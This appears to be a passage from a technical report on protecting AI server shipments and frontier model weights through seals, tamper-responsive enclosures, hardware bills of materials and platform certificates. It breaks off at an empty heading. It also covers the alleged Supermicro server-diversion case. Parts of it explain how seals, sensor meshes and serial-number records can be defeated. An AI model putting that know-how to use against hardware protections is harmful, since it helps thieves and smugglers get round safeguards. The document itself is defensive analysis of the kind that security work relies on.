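These figures are 20 years old and predate the current edition of ISO 17712, so they do not measure the seals on sale today. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud*, the one assessment found from 2020 or later, examined only the security bag described above. It presented five possible ways to conceal that someone had opened the bag, three of which needed only readily available materials and no help from the manufacturer. This does not give a defeat rate for modern seals in general, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away.

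### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston's team traced the weakness to how ordinary seals store evidence of tampering. When someone opens a seal, the damage or electronic record has to remain in the seal until an inspector arrives. Until then, the intruder has access to the seal and can hide the evidence or replace the seal with a fresh copy.

An "anti-evidence" seal holds a secret whose presence shows that nobody has opened the container. Opening the container destroys the secret, and an intruder can't restore it by repairing the seal or replacing it with a perfect copy of the hardware.

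*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) describes a prototype called the Time Trap. When a user switches it on, it picks a random key, and the user's side keeps a copy. Once inside the container, it computes a two-letter code each minute from the key and the time, but its display stays blank. If the container is opened, a sensor detects the light, and the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.

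The inspector who opens the crate at 3:12 should therefore see 3:12 and the right code. If an intruder opened it at 1:40, the display is stuck at 1:40. The intruder could replace the device with a copy that shows 3:12, but would have to guess the code. The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possibilities and a guess has about a 0.6 percent chance of being right. A third letter would cut that chance to 1 in 2,197.

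The inspector also cannot falsely claim to have done the inspection, because headquarters can ask for the code, which only someone who opened the crate would know. The parts for the prototype cost $8 in 2006.

The calculation covers little besides guessing. It leaves out an intruder who reaches the servers without triggering the sensor, which keeps the secret intact, and one who obtained the key from an insider before the shipment left. A failed battery also looks the same as an attack, so a long journey will produce false alarms. Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security as high but described their ratings as speculation, since none of the prototypes was fully developed. Johnston and Warner list further problems, beginning with the complaint that nobody is interested in better seals and including the extra work for users.

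The same principle works for live monitoring. An ordinary alarm sends a signal when something goes wrong, and an attacker can block that signal. The team's "Town Crier" system instead sends a short "all OK" message at intervals, with content that only the owner can predict, so a missing or incorrect message serves as the alarm. The system needs very little bandwidth, which suits moving cargo, but someone has to be ready to respond when the messages stop. Tamper-responsive enclosures also destroy a secret on intrusion, but in their case the equipment itself needs the secret.

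### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced states as adversaries for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, seals containers and monitors the space around them with cameras. If a seal breaks by accident, the recording may show that nobody went near it, and if a camera fails, the seal may still be intact. An attacker has to defeat both and leave no inconsistency between the seal and the recording.

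The combination depends on inspectors having access to it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) note in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that the inspected state owns the facility and that inspectors are absent much of the time. In many situations inspectors are only allowed to watch while the facility's staff apply or remove the seals, which gives a dishonest host a chance to tamper that few seals are designed to withstand. Inspectors also have to be able to return. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. Apart from a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September, its inspectors had been shut out of Iran's facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

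A buyer of AI servers has some advantages over the IAEA, since it can put its own employee at the factory to apply the seals and the crate will normally arrive within weeks. The IAEA's use of cameras is harder to replicate, because the agency mostly watches material that stays in one place, while a server crate moves through vehicles and warehouses that belong to other companies. A warehouse operator's recording is useful against an outside thief but is weak evidence against the operator, who could edit it. The buyer would therefore need its own cameras or at least a protected copy of the footage.

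### An intact seal on a crate of servers

Suppose a factory in Taiwan packs a rack with 18 compute trays into a crate. The buyer's employee applies a numbered strap seal and sends photographs of it directly to a data center in Texas. The crate arrives two weeks later, and an inspector finds that the seal has the right number, shows no damage, and matches the photographs.

An intact strap seal with a matching number is decent evidence that nobody opened the crate without trying to hide it. A thief looking for memory or GPUs would probably have cut the strap and left it, and a customs officer who opened the crate lawfully would have broken it too. The matching number also makes it less likely that someone has mixed up two crates.

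An intact seal does much less to rule out a practiced crew than a careless thief. How much less depends on how often each would leave a seal that passes inspection. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that before the inspection the buyer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has opened the crate. An untouched seal passes 98 percent of the time, in line with Johnston's 2 percent of doubtful cases. If the only worry is a careless thief, whose work would pass 5 percent of the time, an intact seal cuts the chance to about 1 in 20,000. If the worry is the intruder the buyer fears most, a state's crew, and its work would pass 95 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,030.

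With the same numbers, a doubtful seal would raise the estimated chance of a state intrusion to about 1 in 400. Innocent damage would still be much more likely. But for servers that will hold frontier model weights, a 1 in 400 chance is high enough to justify examining all 18 trays.

A seal adds little to such a crew's work. Getting past one took an average of 1.4 minutes in the 244-seal set, about 5 percent of the estimated half hour it took to install a Soviet implant in a typewriter.

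Even if nobody could defeat the seal, it would not rule out every kind of tampering. It covers only the closure it is attached to, and an intruder might go through another panel of the crate. It provides no evidence about what happened in the factory before the employee applied it. It also cannot show that the 18 trays inside are the ones on the order. Once the crew in Texas cuts the strap, the seal no longer protects anything, so the trays need their own seals or a guarded room from then on.

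## Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures

An enclosure covers the whole surface of its contents, which could be a chip, a circuit board, a compute tray or an entire rack, whereas a seal covers a single closure.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several functions that an enclosure can combine. A tamper-evident enclosure has a material, such as a special coating, that deforms permanently when disturbed, and an inspector has to look for the damage. A tamper-resistant enclosure slows an intruder down, for example with hard resin around a circuit board. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion as it happens and a circuit that responds, usually by erasing keys.

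FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store secret keys and compute with them. It has four levels. Level 1 requires little beyond production-grade parts, and level 2 adds the requirement that tampering leave visible evidence. At levels 3 and 4, a device should detect a physical attack and erase its secrets.

Devices at these levels vary widely. Staat and colleagues cite a level 3 Amazon module with a hard metal case that has a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, a level 4 module, has a mesh around it and sensors for voltage and temperature. HP had modules at both levels under the previous version of the standard. According to Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, the only apparent difference was that the level 4 module also erased its keys when the temperature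 left a set range.

Only four devices on sale in April 2025 had a level 4 rating, according to *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone did break an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

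### A mesh that erases keys

A battery-backed mesh surrounds the circuit board of IBM's 4765 module, an expansion card for servers. The mesh is a flexible plastic sheet with four layers of fine conducting tracks that wind back and forth and leave no visible gap. Hard, opaque resin covers the sheet. The module keeps its cryptographic keys in memory that needs constant power, and a small circuit continuously measures the resistance of the tracks. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. The battery powers the memory and the circuit while the module is unplugged, including in transit.

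Track width determines the smallest hole the mesh is sure to detect. If the tracks have width w and the layers leave no gaps, a drill of diameter 2w must cut through at least one track. Test rules for payment terminals use tracks about 0.15 mm wide, which corresponds to a 0.3 mm drill. HP's module reached level 4 even though its mesh had tracks 1 mm wide.

The battery makes such modules awkward to ship. The manufacturer has to switch on the monitoring at the factory, and transport often exposes the module to more heat and vibration than it would meet in use, which makes false alarms more likely. IBM rated the 4765 for operation between 10 and 35 °C. According to Immler and colleagues, such modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out on the way, the keys are lost and nobody can tell whether the module is intact.

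Obermaier and Immler point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) that a circuit running on very little power cannot measure very sensitively. An attacker may also be able to measure a track's resistance and bridge it with a matching resistor.

### A cover that generates the key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a physical property that varies slightly and randomly between copies of a part and is practically impossible to reproduce. Immler and colleagues used one to make a cover that needs no battery. The cover is 14 cm square and contains two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross at 256 points. Each crossing can store a tiny electric charge, and irregularities in the metal make the amount it can store differ slightly from one crossing to the next. A circuit under the cover compares the crossings in pairs, which gives 128 values.

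At the factory, the circuit turns these values into a key, encrypts the device's sensitive data with it and discards the key. It keeps only some data for correcting small measurement errors. Each time the device powers on, the circuit checks the electrodes for breaks, measures the values again and derives the same key. If someone has drilled through the cover, the values have changed and the circuit can no longer derive the key. While the device is running, the sensors keep monitoring the cover, and an alarm erases the decrypted data from memory.

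The team measured 115 covers and drilled into several. A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one electrode in each layer. One affects 16 of the 128 values and the other affects 8, with one value in common, so the hole spoils at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values. Each value contains about 3.46 bits of unpredictable information, so an attacker would have to guess about 23 × 3.46 = 80 bits, or roughly 10²⁴ possibilities.

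Repairing the damage made the attack much easier. After drilling a 5 mm hole and reconnecting the electrodes with thin copper wire, the team found 18 values still spoiled, which left an attacker 62 bits to search. A repaired 0.3 mm hole spoiled only 8 values, or about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer could search, but the attacker would still have to read all the other values through that hole. A second measurement, of the total capacitance at each crossing, would also have raised the alarm in both cases. The team had made the 5 mm attack easier by exposing the target chip and repairing one layer before mounting the cover.

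Temperature also changes the values. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls it a "dilemma" that a cover must react to attacks but tolerate changes in its environment. In a test with one circuit board and three covers, Immler and colleagues handled temperatures from −20 to +60 °C by rounding the values more coarsely. Any tolerance for errors also helps an attacker whose damage is small enough to fall within it.

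This design suits equipment in transit better than a battery-backed mesh because it can sit in a warehouse without power and has no active alarm that a bump could set off. If an intruder opened the device in transit, it would fail when the buyer first started it. The buyer still needs a way to recognize the original key, because otherwise an intruder could replace the whole device, including its cover.

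### Radio reflections inside a server

Staat and colleagues tried a method that can cover a whole server without wrapping it in anything. They put two antennas inside the metal case. One sends radio waves between 2 and 9 GHz, and the other measures how strongly they arrive after bouncing around the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or adding a chip changes the reflections. At each frequency, the system compares the current signal strength H with a reference strength H₀, recorded when the server was certainly intact:

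d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²)

The value d is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. A signal that has fallen to half its reference strength gives d = 0.2. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The team drilled holes in the lid of a working Dell server. For ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a 1 mm thick needle 4 cm into the case while the processor load rose and fell. The system ignored the 30 percent of frequencies that had fluctuated most beforehand. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing under $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

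These positions were all in the area that the antennas covered well, and the needle could reach about 50 others. The team also tested only metal needles, and noted that a very thin wire on a plastic support might be harder to detect. Opening the lid and adding a circuit board should be easier to detect than inserting a needle, which is encouraging for a defense against interdiction. But the server was not moved during the test. Staat and colleagues expect the temperatures, humidity, vibration and shocks of shipping to affect the threshold, and a cable that shifts in transit might be mistaken for tampering.

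A later experiment shows how much ordinary movement matters. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues used a desktop computer, a much narrower band of frequencies and a needle only 0.3 mm thick. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors with adjustable settings, then switched on a fan.

| Reflector settings | Fan during test | Fan when threshold was set | False alarms | Missed needles |
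|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | On | Off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | On | 0% | 22.8% |

Tuning the reflectors removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed at least a fifth of the needles. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would be far too high if each alarm erased keys, because a system that took one reading a minute would raise a false alarm about every 42 minutes. The method might work more easily in the Vera Rubin unit, which NVIDIA describes as having no fans, cables or hoses inside, though flowing coolant could also cause disturbances.

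The panel can also help against an attacker who has built an exact copy of the computer. Such an attacker could work out how a needle changes the signal and transmit another signal that cancels the change. If the reflectors have secret, random settings, the attacker no longer knows what to cancel.

### From a small module to an AI server

Heat is the most obvious obstacle to enclosing an AI server. Immler and colleagues' design fits a heat sink under the cover. NVIDIA's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so four in one tray would produce nearly 5 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the enclosure between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A cooler inside the enclosure would still need a way to move the heat out.

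An enclosure for air-cooled servers needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to check the foam's shape. Coolant pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Or the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would cross the boundary.

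Power and network cables need openings as well. The server has to encrypt whatever it sends through the network cables, or an intruder could read the data without touching the enclosure.

Maintenance may be a harder problem than cooling. Immler and colleagues designed their unit so that not even its owner can service it, which is acceptable for a small module but expensive for a rack. For illustration, if each GPU had a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, a sealed tray of 4 GPUs would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 52 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. They think this would be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

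A rack-sized enclosure would be quicker to design than one for each chip because it would not have to fit closely around particular parts. However, it has more surface for an intruder to search for flaws, and one successful break-in gives access to every GPU inside. The radio system makes repairs easier because staff can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference. Someone trustworthy has to be present during the repair, because any implant added then would become part of the new reference.

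### Evidence or response for AI accelerators

Petrie and Aarne are mainly concerned with an owner who tampers with its own chips to evade an agreement about AI development. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what the chips have done, because an owner could hardly alter many chips unnoticed. If the chips must also comply with rules in the future, the enclosure has to disable them before the owner can get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne list ways to do this, including a capacitor that burns out the chip with a voltage surge and a reactive material that melts it.

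Catching most tampering is less reassuring for the buyer of a server than for someone monitoring an agreement, because one altered server may be enough to steal a model. But a new server contains no weights, so there is no reason to destroy expensive hardware when an alarm goes off in transit. The enclosure only needs to erase a key that identifies the server. If the key is missing, the buyer knows to investigate, much as with Johnston's anti-evidence seals. A false alarm then leads to an inspection and a new key rather than the loss of a rack. Fast erasure matters much more once the server is running and holds weights.

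*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Immler and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open challenge. It also mentions cost, the effect on operations and the time needed to deploy such protection widely.

### The SL5 tamper protection controls

SR-9, one of two controls on tamper protection in the SL5 Standard, applies to accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask for protection wherever confidential data exists unencrypted, not only around the root of trust. This includes the processor cores, which have to decrypt data to compute with it. An enclosure around a small security chip would therefore not be enough, and the parts that need protection also produce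 the most heat.

SR-9(1) calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper technology throughout development, including design, manufacturing and integration. The underlying NIST text also lists delivery. Buyers can do little of this alone. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI developers to approach chip makers before a product's architecture is settled, because anti-tamper features take years to develop.

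Neither control sets a minimum hole size, an acceptable false-alarm rate or a FIPS level for accelerators. Each organization chooses its own mechanisms after assessing its risks, and erasing data is optional. The standard does require at least FIPS 140-3 level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, but it does not settle whether that level is sufficient against the adversary it describes.

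## Hardware bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a structured list of the physical components in a product, with their makers and part numbers. It records what should be inside a server, while an enclosure gives evidence of whether someone got inside. Manufacturers have long kept such lists. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces them to engineering drawings from the First World War that itemized the parts of weapons. Giving the list to the buyer as a security measure is much newer.

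A purchase list shows what the buyer ordered, such as 18 compute trays of a certain model, but usually not the components inside. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components in a product and their versions. A serial-number inventory lists individual units, so two network cards of the same model have separate entries, but it doesn't necessarily include who made the chips on them. A basic hardware bill of materials (HBOM) includes the chip makers, but it may be identical for every tray in a production run.

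### The CISA framework

The main American template is *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), a voluntary framework from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A working group of officials and companies wrote it. The companies included Dell, HP, Amazon and Microsoft but not NVIDIA.

The framework's seven categories of fields cover the list itself (its author and dates), the finished product's version, company names, company locations, component part numbers and descriptions, component versions, and production details such as quantities and lot codes. For a chip, the list can also include the plant that made it, the company that assembled and tested it, and the generation of manufacturing technology. These details matter for AI processors because an entry naming only NVIDIA would omit the plants where other companies made the chip.

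Hardware bills of materials can be nested. A rack's list includes a compute tray, the tray's list includes a network card, and the card's list includes its controller chip. The part number links each list to the one above. Vendors and buyers decide how many levels to include, and CISA warns that important information may be hidden inside an assembly. For example, if the list stops at "network card", the buyer doesn't learn who made the controller.

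CISA expects buyers to use HBOMs for legal compliance, for security and for judging whether parts will remain available. Compliance and availability have little to do with tampering, and the HBOM framework's fields reflect that. It has fields for the latitude and longitude of a manufacturer's headquarters but none named for an individual component's serial number, although a general identifier field might hold one. The framework describes a product at the time of sale and leaves later updates for future work. It allows an entry for a component's firmware provider but does not cover the firmware's history.

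The 2023 edition was still the federal reference in January 2026, when the White House budget office told agencies to set their own security requirements for hardware and software. The office listed the framework as guidance they could use, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), but did not make HBOMs mandatory. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would require some defense contractors to file a bill of materials for the software, data and hardware behind their AI systems, and to supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request.

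### Platform certificates

If an HBOM is just a spreadsheet, anyone with access to the file can edit it, and nothing ties it to a particular machine. A platform certificate addresses both problems. It is a statement, digitally signed by the manufacturer, that ties one device to its model and, if the manufacturer includes them, its serial number and component list. The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry group that also defines the TPM security component introduced earlier. Its *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) sets out version 1.1. The group published version 2.1 in January 2026 and presents its component list as an answer to recent calls for an HBOM.

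The process starts with the TPM. Each TPM has its own key pair, called the endorsement key, and the TPM's maker issues a certificate for it.

After building the server, the manufacturer fills in the platform certificate. It must enter its own name, the server's model and version, and a reference to the certificate for the key in that server's TPM. It may add the server's serial number and a list of components with the maker, model and serial number of each. It then signs all the fields, which protects the list against later edits.

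When the server arrives, the buyer verifies the signature and has the TPM prove that it holds the right private key. A certificate copied from another tray fails this test because the other tray has a different TPM. The buyer then compares the listed parts with the parts in the device, as part of acceptance testing.

The component list makes the certificate useful as an HBOM, but it is optional. Version 1.1 classifies it as "not security related". A buyer who orders a platform certificate without specifying its contents may therefore get one that does not list the GPUs.

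A reseller or integrator that changes the server can issue a delta certificate. It lists only the parts that the company added, changed or removed, refers to the previous certificate, and carries the company's own signature. If several companies make changes, their delta certificates can form a chain. A delta certificate may not cover a replacement of the TPM, because that would break the link to the original certificate. Replacing a main board with a soldered TPM therefore requires a new platform certificate.

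The following invented example shows the records for one compute tray. A network card failed a test at the integrator, which replaced it with another of the same model.

| Part | Model | Factory certificate | Integrator's delta certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main board with TPM | MB-20 | serial 7731 | no entry |
| 2 CPUs | C-9 | serials 101–102 | no entry |
| 4 GPUs | G-5 | serials 201–204 | no entry |
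| 5 drives | D-4 | serials 301–305 | no entry |
| Original network card | N-88 | serial 5501 | removed |
| Replacement network card | N-88 | no entry | added, serial 6120 |
| 24 voltage regulators | V-3 | lot 2631 | no entry |

The buyer crosses out card 5501 on the factory list and adds card 6120. If the tray contains card 6120 but arrived without a delta certificate, someone replaced the card without recording it. An HBOM with only part numbers would not have shown the replacement, because both cards are model N-88.

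Anyone can issue a delta certificate, and the Trusted Computing Group lets the buyer decide which issuers to trust. An intruder who swaps a card could sign a certificate for the new one under an invented company name. The buyer therefore needs a list of the companies allowed to make changes, with their public keys, before the shipment leaves. A dishonest employee at one of those companies could still sign for a doctored card, but the signature would record which company was responsible.

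### Coverage of AI servers

Most makers of servers, laptops and desktops could supply platform certificates by 2023, according to the NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023). Some included them as standard and others sold them as an option. A server's TPM is typically an add-on too, so the buyer may have to order both the TPM and the certificate. The NSA advises buyers to require the certificate in the purchase contract and to require delta certificates from resellers.

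The guide has no breakdown by manufacturer or component, so it does not show whether anyone supplies a full list for an AI rack. The format could hold such a list. Version 2.1 has standard ways to describe storage devices and devices on PCIe, the internal connection that GPUs and network cards commonly use. One certificate can also refer to others, so a certificate for a rack could point to 18 tray certificates, and each of those to certificates for its GPU boards.

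Power parts are harder to cover. A tray's voltage regulators may be listed only by part number and lot, as in the example. The power shelves that supply a whole rack are outside the trays, so they need their own records.

### Intel's Transparent Supply Chain

Lenovo used to sell one of the most detailed records for servers, based on Intel's Transparent Supply Chain program. As the assembly machines built the main board, they listed every part they placed, down to the resistors, with its origin, part number and any serial number. Workers then scanned the barcodes of the parts they installed in the server. Finally, an Intel program recorded the firmware and every part that software could identify, and tied the result to the TPM. Intel signed the data and put it on a website, where the customer could download it along with a tool for checking the server.

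In October 2024 Lenovo marked the server option as withdrawn from marketing, without giving a reason. Its support table shows the option as unavailable for every model in the "GPU Rich" group. The table may reflect the withdrawal, so it isn't good evidence that those models never had the option.

Intel does not appear to have ended the program itself, which it still presents on an undated page as Tiber Transparent Supply Chain. Lenovo's ThinkShield Build Assure service is built on it. The program compares a record made at the factory with another made when the customer first starts the device. Its data file covers processors, storage, memory and add-in cards up to manufacturing level 9, which comes before rack assembly. Intel does not mention power parts.

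Intel also has a newer program, Assured Supply Chain, which records the custody of the chip itself. The chip follows a fixed route through specified plants, and the customer can check which country each step took place in. Intel (2025) planned to offer the program first on selected Core Ultra PC processors, shipping from the third quarter of 2025. A server buyer would want the same record for GPUs.

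### Limits of component lists

Software cannot identify many of the parts in a server. The NSA's free software for making platform certificates collects data from PCIe devices, storage devices and SMBIOS, a table of component information supplied by the server's firmware. It cannot identify a simple voltage regulator, so someone has to open the tray and read the part's markings. Lenovo could list resistors because its machines recorded them during assembly, but software cannot confirm on delivery that the same resistors are still there. An attacker who controls the firmware may also be able to make the SMBIOS data match the bill of materials.

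An automatic check compares the parts on the list with the parts the tray reports. It also misses an implant that does not report itself, because the implant appears in neither set. The circuit in the altered Ledger wallets is the kind of addition that could get past such a check. Finding such an implant takes a visual inspection, an X-ray or some other examination of the parts physically inside the tray.

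An altered chip can have the correct part number, because the number identifies a design but does not prove that the factory followed it. Someone could also load malicious firmware onto a genuine network card without changing its part number or serial number. Detecting this requires a separate list of approved firmware hashes signed by the manufacturer. The NSA recommends asking for one, but in 2023 it still described such lists as a technology under development.

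A compromised manufacturer can sign a false list. Mossad could have given Hezbollah a complete, signed HBOM that described the pagers' batteries as ordinary. A thief who has stolen a manufacturer's signing key could also sign a false list. A second signature helps only if the second signer has checked the hardware. Under the Lenovo arrangement, Intel signed data that Lenovo's factory had collected, which protected the file against later changes but not against false entries. CISA leaves how to verify an HBOM's own origin and integrity to future work.

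Honest mistakes are probably much more common than deliberately false lists. CISA notes that "Samsung DDR4 64GB Memory" could refer to 21 different part numbers, and that the same Cisco part can appear under the name and number of Cerent, a company Cisco bought. If harmless differences like these regularly set off alarms, staff may start to ignore the alarms.

Software bills of materials (SBOMs) give some idea of how incomplete such records can be. Nocera and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, examined 186 open-source projects and found that only 7 percent of the SBOM files had all the mandatory fields. Hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) may be more complete where factory machines generate them, but Tate, Jones and Dennis (2024) note in *Comparing Bills of Materials* that work on SBOMs "far outpaces" work on HBOMs.

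### Recalls, counterfeits and later checks

HBOMs are still worth having, and their strongest benefit may be helping operators find affected hardware after someone discovers a bad part. Suppose a laboratory discovers an implant in a voltage regulator from lot 2631. An operator with 20,000 trays can search its lists for that lot and might find it in 300 trays. Without the lists, it would have to treat all 20,000 as suspect. The search also works when a company has sold the same hardware under several brands, as with the ZBT routers, provided the lists name the real manufacturer.

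The same search helps when the government bans another company. CISA notes that a supplier's statement that its product contains no banned parts is reliable only for the day it was made. A buyer with an HBOM can check again after each new ban.

Signed lists also hinder counterfeiters, who can print a convincing label but normally don't have the manufacturer's signing key. The NSA expects platform certificates to help detect counterfeit devices, counterfeit components and swapped parts. Even a team working for a state can't simply replace a listed network card with a doctored one that reports a different serial number. It has to alter the original card, copy its identity or add something that stays hidden, all of which take more preparation than a swap.

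Finally, a list gives later inspectors something to compare the server with. A detailed parts list could have helped NSA staff settle their argument in 1984 over whether the circuits in the embassy typewriter belonged there. A technician who finds an unfamiliar chip in a compute tray three years after delivery will face the same problem, and will need a list that includes individual chips, not just the "main board".

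## Serial numbers, chip identities and custody records

Component lists and custody records identify a server by a number, so they are useful only while that number belongs to the right machine. A server's "identity" can mean the serial number printed on its label, a secret key inside one of its chips, or the database entry that gives its location.

Anyone with a label printer can copy a printed serial number. Servers usually also store the number in firmware, where software can read it. That copy is harder to change than a sticker, but smugglers have reportedly changed it. Asia Financial's *Nvidia Looking Into How Its Chips Ended Up In China* describes a December 2024 report by The Information that some customers had copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers with NVIDIA chips and attached them to other machines, and that smugglers had sometimes changed the numbers in the operating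 system. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that recent Supermicro inspections had not caught them.

A chip's identity is the private key in its root of trust. The chip never releases this key, so copying it would take a difficult physical attack.

A database entry records that a person or a scanner reported a unit in a particular place at a particular time. It may be accurate when it is made and out of date a month later. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and that GIGABYTE then confirmed the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. The shipping record was apparently correct, but it no longer showed where the servers were.

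### The binding problem

Custody is only as good as the link between the object and its record. Keeping that link intact is the binding problem.

Suppose an intruder steals a compute tray with the serial number 4410 and puts its label on a doctored tray of the same model. At the data center, a worker scans the label and finds a custody record with no gaps. Everyone who wrote an entry was honest, but after the swap they were unknowingly recording the movements of the doctored tray.

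Smugglers exploit the same weakness by removing the genuine server and leaving a substitute for inspectors to count.

### The Supermicro indictment

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The charges concern illegal exports to China, not spying through altered servers, but the alleged scheme is the clearest recent large-scale example of records that didn't match the machines they described.

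The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers with restricted chips and pose as the final user. According to the department, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

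Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) gives this as the value of the diverted servers, but the Justice Department's text gives it as the value of the purchases. The text's only figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Its quantities also differ, since it describes thousands of dummy servers but quotes an FBI official who refers to hundreds of diverted ones.

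The dummies were non-working replicas. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set them up wherever Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, so that Supermicro's compliance team would think it had found the expected machines. Some were in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacking the dummies in Supermicro packaging.

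Some of the alleged deception did not involve labels, so better labels would not have prevented it. According to Scannell's account of the indictment, one auditor was away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies instead. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Supermicro's compliance staff had put shipments on hold, and that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-center space.

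Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Sun's plea makes the general outline of the scheme more credible, but the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

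Supermicro is not a defendant. Gerut reports that an investigation led by Supermicro's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and that the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. In a separate case in August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from NVIDIA and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

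### How a chip proves that it holds its key

An inspector can check a chip's identity without seeing its private key. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge. The chip computes a response with its private key, and the laptop checks the response with the public key from the manufacturer's records.

In a toy example of RSA, a common signature method, the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. "Mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33.

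1. The laptop picks 5 at random and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip computes 5⁷ mod 33 = 14 and sends back 14.
3. The laptop computes 14³ mod 33 = 5. This matches the challenge, so the laptop accepts the response.

Someone who recorded this exchange can't reuse it. If the next challenge is 8, the old response of 14 still gives 5, so the laptop rejects it. The correct response is 8⁷ mod 33 = 2, which the laptop accepts because 2³ = 8.

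An attacker could break this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and computing the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody is known to be able to factor with ordinary computers. Real devices also sign a hash of the challenge, usually together with other data.

A correct response shows only that something with access to the private key produced it. To identify the server in the room, the inspector also needs a reliable list of which key belongs to which server and some assurance that the response came from that machine.

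### Which check would have exposed the dummies

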